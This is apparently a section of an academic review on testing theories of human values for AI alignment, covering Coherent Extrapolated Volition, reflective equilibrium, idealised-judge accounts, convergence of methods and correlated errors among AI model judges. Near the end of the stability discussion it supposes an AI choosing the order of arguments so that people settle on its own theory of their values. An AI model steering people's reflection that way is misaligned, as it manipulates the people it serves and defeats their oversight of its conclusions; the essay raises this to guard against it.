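The most ambitious proposal for using reflection in AI is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred wouldn't just hand him box A. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's volition. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends the idea to everyone and to much harder questions. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together as a society. It would then act on those predicted wishes where they agree.

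Yudkowsky also wants the process to be consistent under reflection, so that it counts only the desires people would want it to count. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky would leave the wish to kill Steve out of Fred's volition.

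He names three quantities that limit how far an AI should trust such predictions:

- **Spread:** the prediction scatters over many outcomes, because small events could lead the person to different conclusions.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict each other. Someone might not want a banana if he had one, and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance:** the result is hard to explain to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree with it, at medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

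As these grow, an AI should become reluctant to act on a predicted "yes" much sooner than on a predicted "no". For example, an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand is a good reason not to destroy any cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it. When the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer. Yudkowsky was still changing his mind as he wrote, and later in the essay he treats the rules about how strongly to act as optional.

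If CEV were the standard, a theory of human values would succeed by matching the conclusions on which people's extrapolated wishes agree. When those conclusions are a short distance from people's current views, researchers could test the theory by explaining it to people, which is close to asking for their endorsement. At medium distance, people would at first reject a correct conclusion, so testing for reflective stability adds something to asking for endorsement. At long distance, no living person could check the theory.

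### Two arguments and two endpoints

A process of reflection can have several possible stable views, which further reflection wouldn't change. Suppose Ana hasn't decided whether her family or her colleagues should come first on ordinary evenings, and she is about to hear two arguments.

- **Childhood:** her son will only be this age once, while the office will have another deadline next month.
- **Reliance:** her colleagues have planned tonight around her, and she shouldn't let down people who are counting on her.

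Either argument would persuade her while she is undecided, and whichever she accepted would give her a principle for answering the other. If she accepts that things that can't happen again come first, she can answer that her colleagues can have her help tomorrow. If she accepts that she mustn't let down people who are counting on her tonight, she can answer that her son has his father with him.

| Ana's view beforehand | After the childhood argument | After the reliance argument |
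|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Family first | Colleagues first |
| Family first | Family first | Family first |
| Colleagues first | Colleagues first | Colleagues first |

If Ana hears the childhood argument first, she ends up putting family first, and hearing both arguments again will not change her mind. If she hears the reliance argument first, she ends up just as firmly on the other side. In both cases, her principles fit her judgements. A researcher who met her after only one of these discussions would find a stable view and have no sign that she could have settled just as firmly on the opposite one.

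Order affects real moral judgements too, including those of experts. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and comparison groups the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In their 2015 study, the effect was no smaller when participants had to wait and think about other ways of describing the case, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion. These were brief surveys, so longer reflection might reduce the effect, but people's own reports of stability are not enough to show that their judgements are stable.

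Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent endpoints, and he would be content with any of them as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. That may be reasonable for someone designing a future, although "nice" is a further standard that doesn't come from the process. But accepting any of several endpoints doesn't help someone judge whether a theory has correctly stated Ana's priorities.

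Researchers can't make Ana hear an argument for the first time twice, but they can vary the order in which many people like her hear the arguments. If nearly all of them end up putting family first whatever the order, the claim that people like Ana put family first looks sound. If the order determines what half of them conclude, a better theory would be that their values leave the question open.

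### People who never change their minds

Some people keep their values after reflection because they reject every argument against what they already believe. R(v) = v holds for these people whatever their values are, so their stability shows how they respond to arguments but not whether their beliefs are right.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a related problem in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone whose considered judgement is that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He applies the method of reflective equilibrium without making a mistake and still endorses random killing, yet his view is unreasonable. A defender of the method could allow only reasonable judgements into the process at the start. But then the defender needs something other than reflective equilibrium to determine which judgements are reasonable, and most of what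 makes the final view reasonable is settled before reflection begins.

Defenders can reply that such a person has probably reached only a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, he would have to consider rival principles and psychological explanations of why killing appeals to him. This would probably change many real people's minds, though we can imagine someone who could fit all of it into his view. Nielsen argues in defence that people have to begin from the convictions they have, because there is nowhere else to begin.

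The random killer is a bigger problem for ethics than for a theory of what people value. A theory that includes killing among his values may be right about him. The man who rejects every argument is a more serious problem for such a theory, because he would keep a false account of himself as firmly as a true one. If he is convinced that he values honesty more than money, but cheats his customers every week, a stability test will confirm his flattering account.

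### What a fully informed judge would have to know

One way to deal with biased or lazy reflection is to imagine a judge who has no such limits. On full-information accounts, a person's good is what she would want if she knew everything relevant about her options, including what each would be like to live through. These accounts concern well-being, but they use the same kind of idealised judge as a demanding stability test. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable.

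One of his reasons is that some experiences rule out others. Sobel (2009) recalls the example of first kisses in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, a judge would need to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anyone, and after the first she no longer could. Murphy (1999) quotes a broader version of Sobel's objection, that the limitations these accounts remove are part of what enables people to value things as they do. A judge who had lived ten thousand lives might not be able to care about a village wedding as the bride does.

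Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also questions whether anyone could view all her possible lives from a single perspective. According to a review by Norlin (1995), another of Rosati's arguments is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. It isn't obvious why Ana should defer to a being who remembers every career and family she could have had.

The best reply to the problem of incompatible experiences is to require less of the person's reflection. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination. Ana has already spent hundreds of evenings at home and hundreds at work, so she can compare them without a superhuman memory. The objection is much stronger against a theory that claims to rank whole lives.

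Rosati also worries about personal ideals. If Ana is very ambitious but wants to become less so, a fully informed Ana with the same ambition might only advise her on how to get promoted. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivational system, so Ana's informed self would also have her wish to be less ambitious. This reply still leaves her informed self to decide how much that wish counts against her ambition.

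### Why should better-informed desires count for more?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why informed desires should count for more than actual ones. People make sure their watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. In Enoch's view, better conditions for judging likewise make sense if they help people find an independent answer. But someone who holds that informed desires make things valuable denies that there is an independent answer, and so seems to have no reason to prefer informed desires to the ones people already have.

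Sobel defended the preference for informed desires, though he had earlier criticised full-information accounts. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order so that she can taste each one as it really is, and they don't need a view about which she ought to prefer. Similarly, if someone wants a thing only because she misunderstands it, in a sense she doesn't want the thing itself, and information corrects this. Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already granted that his objection is weaker against philosophers who offer idealisation as a replacement for the ordinary idea of value.

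Sobel's reply works well for factual mistakes. If Ana stays late because she wrongly thinks her manager will sack her for leaving at six, learning the truth helps show what she wants. Sobel's reply gives less support to other improvements that people often include in ideal reflection, such as more empathy, more consistency or a calmer mood, because these could change Ana's desires without correcting any of her beliefs.

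It is also unclear how much Enoch's argument affects CEV. A comment on *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's 1994 paper, quotes Enoch and raises this doubt. Enoch argues against the claim that idealised responses make something valuable. An engineer could treat CEV as a sensible way to choose an AI's goals without making that claim, but would then need another reason to think its results are good.

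### Who chooses the process?

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that a thing is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. Carlsmith had long found the view attractive, but he doubts that anyone can specify the idealised version. He imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists without false statements or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Beforehand he might call this brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would say that it had opened his eyes. To apply the view to him, someone has to decide whether his idealised self has read the novel.

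In a stranger example, Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something it can't explain to a human. Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies, but the being tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. The being may have understood something precious, or it may have stopped sharing Carlsmith's values long ago. Carlsmith wonders whether there is any fact about which of these is true.

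He considers three ways to choose a process of reflection, and finds problems with each:

- **Ignore the person's own attitudes** and require, for example, full information. Facts alone don't settle how to resolve a conflict between two things someone wants for their own sake, and the order in which she learns them may matter.
- **Use the process she now favours.** She may be torn between several, or favour one that she would regret.
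- **Use the process she would favour after reflecting.** This is circular, and a person who had been brainwashed could sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

The third problem affects any stability test that asks people at the end whether they are happy with the process they went through, because nearly any process that changes people's values can also change their opinion of it.

Carlsmith also gives the best reply to his own doubts, which is to tolerate some vagueness. Different reasonable processes may agree. Even if they don't, hardly any of them would lead him to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. A theory of human values could therefore be right about a great deal while leaving some rankings open. On the open questions, Carlsmith thinks people have to create their values by choosing, because no hypothetical self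 can settle the matter for them. If an AI announced Ana's ranking before she had chosen, it would be reporting something that doesn't yet exist.

Deferring to a process of reflection is also riskier for some people than for others. Someone who is unsure what she values has little to lose, but someone with firm convictions could lose them to a process that nobody understands very well.

### Leaving the problem to wiser selves

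Perhaps nobody has to choose the perfect process of reflection now, because an AI could simulate thoughtful people in good conditions, give them as long as they need, and let them work out what people value. Alignment researchers debated this plan in 2018, after one of them had argued that different methods of finding out people's values give different answers in unfamiliar situations. A defender of the plan asked why the simulated people's conclusions wouldn't match human values, and how anyone could do better if they didn't.

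A sceptic replied that people can already describe ways the plan might fail. Social pressure within the simulated group could distort its discussions. The strange environment could twist what its members care about, or they could fall for a world designed to look much better than it is. If people can explain in advance how the procedure might give a wrong answer, they can't define the right answer as whatever the procedure produces.

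The defender pointed out that the simulated people could think of these failures too. They could isolate part of their group and examine its behaviour from outside, and so guard against any problem that someone today can anticipate.

The sceptic accepted that this would help, but didn't want to rely on it. The simulated people might never notice a danger that someone else had thought of, or might notice it only after they had altered themselves. Adding many more kinds of people would make it more likely that someone noticed, but would also give the group more ways to go wrong socially.

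Another participant doubted that people today are better placed to solve the problem than their successors would be. The sceptic answered that people understand the pressures on themselves better than those on a simulated society, and agree more with their own values than with the values that society might develop. On this view, people should work on questions about values early and leave the technical problems for later. One participant suggested that the simulated people would need to start with a critical set of considerations, but not a complete theory of values, and the sceptic agreed.

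The sceptic's worry about noticing too late suggests that present people should be able to inspect the result and reject it. Yudkowsky discusses such a safeguard, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single yes or no. But he also points out that if Americans in 1800 had been able to see the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and they could have vetoed that future. A veto can therefore block a process that improves people's values as well as one that corrupts them.

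A compromise would be to ask Ana at regular intervals whether she approves of how her views are changing, and to record her answers. If she approves in February of what she expects to think in March, and does the same each month until December, she has at least accepted each step along the way. The January Ana might still reject the views she holds in December, and researchers should report that disagreement instead of automatically siding with the later Ana.

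### What researchers can measure now

Deliberative polls show how a few days of reflection affect people's views, though nobody can observe the effects of a century of it. In this method, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants discuss the issues in moderated groups, question experts, and then take the survey again.

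In 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that supporters of the two main parties had moved closer together on policy, compared with a control group that did not deliberate. In 2024, they reported that participants still differed from the control group about a year after the event, both in how they intended to vote and in how they voted. The researchers attribute this difference to greater political engagement.

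So a weekend of deliberation can have effects that last a year, but this is still indirect evidence about values. Someone can vote differently without having kept every opinion she formed that weekend. She can also change her opinion of a policy because she learned what it costs, even though her values stayed the same. And opinion changes can fade, as most of the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

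A poll with one round of deliberation can't show whether people have reached a fixed point, because that depends on whether another round would change their answers. For example, views are settling if 40% of participants change their answer to a question in the first round, 15% in the second and 4% in the third, but not if 40% change it in every round. Researchers would have to track individuals, because the overall result stays the same when equal numbers move in opposite directions.

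Computer simulations can repeat the process as often as researchers like. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built one in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). A simulated agent starts with a set of commitments, which are sentences it accepts or rejects, and the logical relations between the sentences are known. It chooses the theory that scores best given its commitments, then revises its commitments to score best given that theory, and continues until neither step changes anything. The score is a weighted sum:

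Score = α × account + β × systematicity + γ × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory fits the agent's current commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when the agent has kept more of its original commitments. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

The choice of weights can decide where an agent ends up. In an invented example, Ana could reach either of two endpoints, both with a perfect account score of 1. In the first, she keeps nearly all her original judgements but needs many principles. In the second, she has one simple principle but gives up several judgements.

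| Endpoint | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score if systematicity weighs 0.5 and faithfulness 0.2 | Score if systematicity weighs 0.2 and faithfulness 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many principles | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| One principle | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

With the first set of weights, Ana should adopt the single principle, and with the second she should keep her many principles. Logic doesn't determine how much simplicity is worth, so whoever sets the weights is making a judgement about how Ana ought to reflect.

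In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used this model to test whether agents who start with different views come to agree. The simulations increased agreement but didn't lead to a unique result. This supports a moderate position, on which reflection rules out many views without selecting a single one. The agents are much simpler than people, who have to work out what their principles imply and may care about things they can't put into words.

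AI systems can now take part in people's reflection, which makes the results harder to interpret. In a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, Americans read advice from an early version of ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgements even when they knew that it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it. Because participants can't reliably say how much an AI has influenced them, a study of AI-assisted reflection needs a comparison group that reflects without the AI.

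### When stability is evidence and when it is a definition

If someone still accepts an account of her values after reflection, that is evidence for the account only if she would probably have rejected a false one. Suppose 90% of right accounts survive a month of reflection. If 90% of wrong accounts survive too, as they might with someone who rarely changes her mind, the likelihood ratio is 1 and survival is no evidence that an account is right. If reflection exposes 60% of wrong accounts, the ratio is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and confidence in an account that survives rises from 50% to 69%. Researchers could estimate how often reflection exposes errors by including a few false claims that they can check, such as a wrong statement about how someone spends her money. They would then count how many people correct these claims by the end of the month.

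An account of someone's values that doesn't survive their reflection may still have been right when it was made. Suppose an AI reports in January that Ana puts her career first, and by June, after much thought, she puts her family first. She may have discovered that the report was mistaken, or she may have changed. Her records from before January could help show which. If she had been turning down promotions for years to be at home, the report was probably wrong. If she had spent those years seeking promotions and was pleased to get them, it was more likely right at the time.

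Someone could instead define a person's values as whatever would survive ideal reflection. This fits badly with a theory of what people value now, because a man who would give up a grudge after thinking it over still holds it today. It makes more sense for choosing the long-term goals of a powerful AI, where people may want their future judgement to correct their present one. But it also gives great power to whoever runs the reflection. Ana ends up putting either family or colleagues first, depending on which argument she hears first, so an AI that chose the order could make either account of her values stable. Under this definition, the AI would then have made its own theory correct. Researchers who treat stability only as evidence can discount a result that the AI arranged, and they can have someone else choose the arguments and their order before the AI proposes its theory.

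## Is it evidence when different methods give the same answer?

The criterion of convergence is that different methods should lead to the same result. It relies on the idea that it would be odd for several methods to be wrong in the same way. For example, Ana's diary, office records and considered opinion might all indicate that she puts family first. An AI that chooses which arguments she hears can influence her considered opinion, but it can't change the diary she kept last year or the times she left the office.

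In the standard example, from early twentieth-century physics, Jean Perrin compared several very different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and they gave similar values. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought this agreement would be miraculous if matter were not made of molecules and atoms. There was no reason to expect a fault in one of Perrin's methods to produce the same wrong number as a fault in another.

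### What happens when methods share an error

Suppose 90% of right theories and 30% of wrong ones pass each of three tests, so a pass on each test has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the tests err independently, a right theory passes all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a wrong one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The combined ratio is 27, which raises confidence from 0.5 to about 0.96. But if a shared source of error makes the tests always err together, any theory that passes one test passes all three. Three passes are then no stronger evidence than one, and confidence rises only to 0.75.

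Even a small shared error makes agreement between tests much weaker evidence. Suppose that one wrong theory in ten has some appeal that gets it through every test, while the other wrong theories pass each test independently, just often enough to keep the overall pass rate for wrong theories at 30% per test. A wrong theory then passes all three tests about 11% of the time, so the ratio falls from 27 to 6.6 and confidence falls to 0.87. Even a hundred more tests with the same weakness could not raise the ratio above 10, because at least a tenth of wrong theories would pass them all.

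Philosophers of science call this kind of agreement robustness. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins wrote of simplified models of animal populations that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and experiments in 1981, and warned that methods often look more independent than they are. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993. They argued that if one of several models is known to be true, whatever all the models imply is true, but that if every model is false, their agreement may only reflect something the modellers built into all of them.

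Researchers might infer Ana's values from her office hours, her spending and her holiday bookings, using three models that all assume she picks what she values most, apart from random slips. If she gives in to pressure from colleagues in all three areas, all three models will indicate that she prefers work, whether or not she does.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach argues that the usual formal accounts of diverse evidence don't capture what scientists are looking for. On his account, a new method adds diversity when its result counts against a rival explanation that the earlier results didn't rule out. Suppose Ana tells a survey that family comes first. She may just want to look like a devoted parent. An interview that gives the same answer does little to rule this out, but finding the same answer in a diary she never expected anyone to read would do more.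 She may still be sincerely wrong about herself, and researchers could check that by looking at what she did on evenings when nobody was pressing her to stay. So researchers who already have two methods that agree should ask what else could explain the agreement, and choose a third method that would test that explanation.

### Checking that two methods measure the same value

A score depends on the method as well as on what the researchers want to measure. For example, people who give high ratings to everything will seem to care a lot about family, career and anything else on the list. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and examining all the correlations together. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall in perfect step, and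 0 means they show no such relationship.

This invented matrix covers two values, each measured with a survey and with records of how people spent their time. The figures in brackets show how consistent each measure's results are when researchers repeat it.

| | Family, survey | Career, survey | Family, records | Career, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, survey | (0.85) | | | |
| Career, survey | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
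| Family, records | **0.55** | 0.10 | (0.75) | |
| Career, records | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.25 | (0.70) |

The bold figures are correlations between measurements of the same value by different methods. Campbell and Fiske wanted these to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different values, whether those were measured by different methods (0.10 and 0.05) or by the same method (0.30 and 0.25). This matrix meets those requirements. If the two survey scores had correlated at 0.70, the survey would mostly have been measuring people's general readiness to call things important. With three or more values, the correlations between values should also follow the same pattern whichever method the researchers use.

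Campbell and Fiske looked for real matrices and found only a few, most of which did badly. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' honesty had a correlation of only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty, but 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, so the children were probably reporting a general good or bad impression. In another study, researchers measured people's attitudes to their bosses with both interviews and a checklist of traits, and the two measures had a correlation of −0.10. The correlation of 0.64 that the interviewers found between attitudes to fathers and to bosses was therefore not evidence of a general attitude to authority.

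Psychologists still use the matrix, and Marsh et al. have recently extended it. It has an important limitation for a theory of values because correlations compare people with each other. If everyone overstated the importance of family by two points, every figure in the matrix would stay the same. People who claimed to care most about family would still spend the most time at home, even if they all put career first. The two theories about Ana disagree about how her own values rank, so researchers would also have to compare the rankings each method gives for the same person.

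### How well do statements, choices and experience agree?

In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed studies that compared people's stated attitudes with their behaviour, and found correlations that were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. Stephen Kraus's 1995 review of 88 studies found a higher average correlation of 0.38, but this still means that attitudes accounted for only about 14% of the variation in behaviour. Some of the gap is noise, since what someone does on one evening is a poor measure of a lasting value.

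In a 2012 study, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues asked people to imagine choices, such as one between a job that paid more and one that allowed more sleep. People said which option they would choose and which would make them happier, and the two answers matched about 83% of the time. This is much better agreement, but both answers came from the same questionnaire, and nobody actually made the choice or experienced the result.

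People's reports of how they felt during an activity can differ a lot from what they say in surveys about what matters to them. In a study published in 2004 by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 909 working women in Texas went through the previous day episode by episode and rated how they had felt. They enjoyed looking after their children less than watching television, though hardly any of them would have said in a survey that television mattered more to them than their children.

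These studies mostly concern attitudes and happiness, so they are only a rough guide to values. But they suggest that different methods don't automatically agree, and a theory of values that achieved such agreement would pass a test that many psychological measures fail.

### Armstrong's argument about unfamiliar conditions

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Why we need a theory of human values* (2018) that methods that agree today might stop agreeing once an AI has changed people's lives. He considered several ways of finding out what someone values, including looking at their choices, statements and regrets, and working out what they would conclude after idealised reflection. In everyday life these methods roughly agree. People who regret something tend to avoid it next time, and will say they didn't like it.

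Armstrong compares this to a town where every day is either sunny or a snowstorm. The townspeople can tell which kind of day it is from air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover or temperature alone. Then the town gets its first rainstorm, or a meteor hits it, and these indicators are no longer correlated.

Agreement between methods may also depend on ordinary conditions, and people want AI to change those conditions. A world without absolute poverty would be both very unfamiliar and very welcome. Suppose an AI takes over all the work in Ana's office, but she keeps her job and her salary. She still goes in every day, says she would rather be at home, never regrets a day at the office, and decides after a month of reflection that she ought to move to the coast and paint. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask whether her AI assistant should go by her statements or her regrets, because by then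 the methods no longer agree with each other, let alone track some underlying set of values. Choosing the method that best matches her values in the new conditions would require a definition of those values, which the methods were supposed to provide.

Armstrong also points out that the methods fail in ordinary conditions. In 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose, so anyone who assumed they were playing to win would have misread them. People make insincere statements in political debates and in court. They also pay to be frightened by films, which is a problem for methods that rely on emotion. People are quite good at spotting these exceptions. It is as if the town's indicators disagreed only at weekends, and everyone knew to ignore them then.

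People can't turn their sense of when to distrust a statement about values into an explicit rule that a programmer could use, and they disagree about some cases. Armstrong notes that some economists deny that mental illness exists, while psychiatrists and most other people are sure that it does. Programmers could use human judgement to correct each method, and then to correct the corrections, but people's judgements about what is rational are also inconsistent. Armstrong concludes that researchers need a better theory of what values are. His own attempt has three parts: a definition of a person's basic preferences, a way to combine them, and some guarantee that different choices in the first two parts won't lead to terrible outcomes.

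A critic of the argument thought that researchers should combine several methods because each fails differently, just as the average of fifty amateur forecasts often beats one expert. The comparison only partly works, because fifty forecasts of tomorrow's temperature all estimate the same number. If the methods have come to measure different things, their average may not measure anything, like the average of a temperature and an air pressure. Combining them makes more sense as a safeguard. An AI that took an action only when nearly all the methods supported it wouldn't need to know which was right, although it might do very little, as the critic admitted about a similar rule.

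Researchers can also look for agreement in a wider range of conditions before they rely on it. *Conditional revealed preference*, a forum post, argues that a claim about someone's real values should predict what she would do in substantially different situations, such as if she had different information or expected the people around her to behave differently. People often go through large changes, such as winning a lottery, going on parental leave, retiring early or moving abroad. If their statements, choices and regrets still agreed after changes like these, researchers would have less reason to expect them to disagree after the next one. This can't settle what would happen in conditions that nobody has lived through.

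### Do several AI systems count as several methods?

It would be easy to ask ten AI systems for a theory of Ana's values and see whether they agree. Whether this amounts to ten different methods depends on how often the systems make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured on questions with known answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a stronger effect in a specialised subject,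 where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A formula from survey statistics converts shared errors into an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

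independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven developers, which had to decide how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 judges, and even an unlimited supply of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

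*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on deciding which of two responses to a request is better, a task closer to values.

| Panel | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 1.9 |
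| The six together with five smaller open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were each right on more than 90% of these pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker models doubled the effective number of judges, but the majority vote of the three leading models alone was still slightly more accurate. On a second dataset, built for research on safe responses, the three models averaged 71% accuracy, while their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

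People share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the nine models, although this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

All these figures depend on an answer key, and there is no key for a real person's values. The correlation might well be higher for values. Models learn from overlapping text, so if ten systems reported that Ana puts family first, they could all be repeating what people usually say about themselves. Shared training would also make agreement among AI philosophers weaker evidence that they have found the truth about ethics.

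Researchers could roughly measure the problem by giving several AI systems the same simulated people with planted values and counting the mistakes the systems share. They could also choose systems that are less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much structure two models' answers to open-ended questions shared by testing how much smaller a file-compression program could make the answers when it compressed them together instead of separately. Among 38 models, shared errors on ten other tests, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. The relationship is modest, and nobody has shown that it holds for research on values, but researchers could apply the measure there because it doesn't require an answer key.

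Giving the systems different evidence would probably help more. If one system saw only Ana's diary, another only her office records and a third only interviews with her sister, their agreement would be harder to explain by a quirk in the data. They might still share a habit of interpretation, such as taking every late night as a sign of ambition.

### An error that all human methods might share

Some philosophers suspect that human judgements about value share a fault that comparing people, or methods that rely on people, could not reveal. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that they were given a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary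 debunking arguments, natural selection acted like the pill, because it shaped people's values through their effects on survival and reproduction and had no tendency to make those values correct. If so, people's agreement that their own children matter more than strangers is like agreement among people who all took the same pill.

Some debunking arguments target more values than others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Sharon Street's argument covers all values, if they are supposed to match facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Dale and Saad consider the most ambitious version, on which people's values are deeply mistaken and can't be corrected. They point out that telling an AI to follow the true moral theory wouldn't avoid the problem, because choosing that criterion is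 also a value judgement with an evolutionary history.

They stress that such arguments are extremely controversial and that the ones aimed at all values are arguably the least plausible. Someone may reasonably reject an argument that goes against a huge share of her beliefs. Street herself concludes that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, in which case evolution could have shaped the facts along with the attitudes. Dale and Saad doubt that this fully solves the problem, since her view might be open to debunking too.

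The threat is much smaller for a theory of what people value. Even if natural selection explains why Ana is attached to her son, she is still attached to him, and a theory that includes this attachment is correct. Evolution would be a shared source of error only if someone took agreement between methods as evidence that family is worth putting first. Debunking could still matter for a test of reflective stability because, as Dale and Saad note, people may want their values to take account of the best evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. Ana might give up some of her values after learning their history, so a theory of what she would value after reflection would have to predict which ones.

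### What disagreement shows

Suppose the methods give different results for Ana. In a survey, she puts family well above career. Her diary shows that she enjoys her mornings at work more than her evenings with a tired child. She also stays late at work, even when nobody asks her to.

When methods disagree, one of them may be faulty. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, because people can tell a survey that family comes first without giving anything up for it. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, a forum post, describes someone who announced the highest aim of human existence as a teenager and later found this embarrassing. The post holds that he had been wrong about his own values. A commenter replied that the teenager's values had simply changed, and that there was no need to suppose a deeper, unobservable value that had stayed the same.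 A claim that a method is faulty is most convincing when someone can identify the fault and remove it. If Ana's survey answers drop closer to her behaviour once she is sure that nobody will read them, her earlier answers probably reflected her wish to look good.

The methods may instead be measuring different things that share a name. Psychologists measured the need for achievement both with questionnaires and by analysing stories that people made up about pictures, and the two scores hardly correlated. In 1989, David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that both were valid measures of different motives. The stories better predicted what people did spontaneously over many years, while the questionnaires better predicted deliberate choices in a particular situation. In 2009, Mathew White and Paul Dolan asked people how rewarding their daily activities were as well as how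 pleasant. Time with children was relatively more rewarding than pleasant, and watching television was relatively more pleasant than rewarding. The Texan mothers' ratings of enjoyment may therefore have been accurate without showing what the mothers valued most.

There may also be no fact to find. In experiments from 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a fault in the method. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money and controls for every explanation they could think of, but the effect remained. Slovic came to explain such reversals by saying that people construct a different preference in response to each question. In *The Mind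 Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater goes further and denies that people have hidden beliefs and desires to discover.

Further measurements can help distinguish these possibilities. If Ana's survey score and her diary score each stay steady for a year and predict different parts of her life, she probably has two distinct attitudes that the word "value" covers. If her ranking of family and career reverses whenever the researchers change the order of the questions, she may have no settled ranking, in which case a theory that gives her one is wrong even if half of the results support it. A good theory would predict which methods should disagree about her and in which direction. If it correctly predicted that Ana would rate evenings at home as less pleasant than work but more rewarding, that disagreement would be evidence in its favour.

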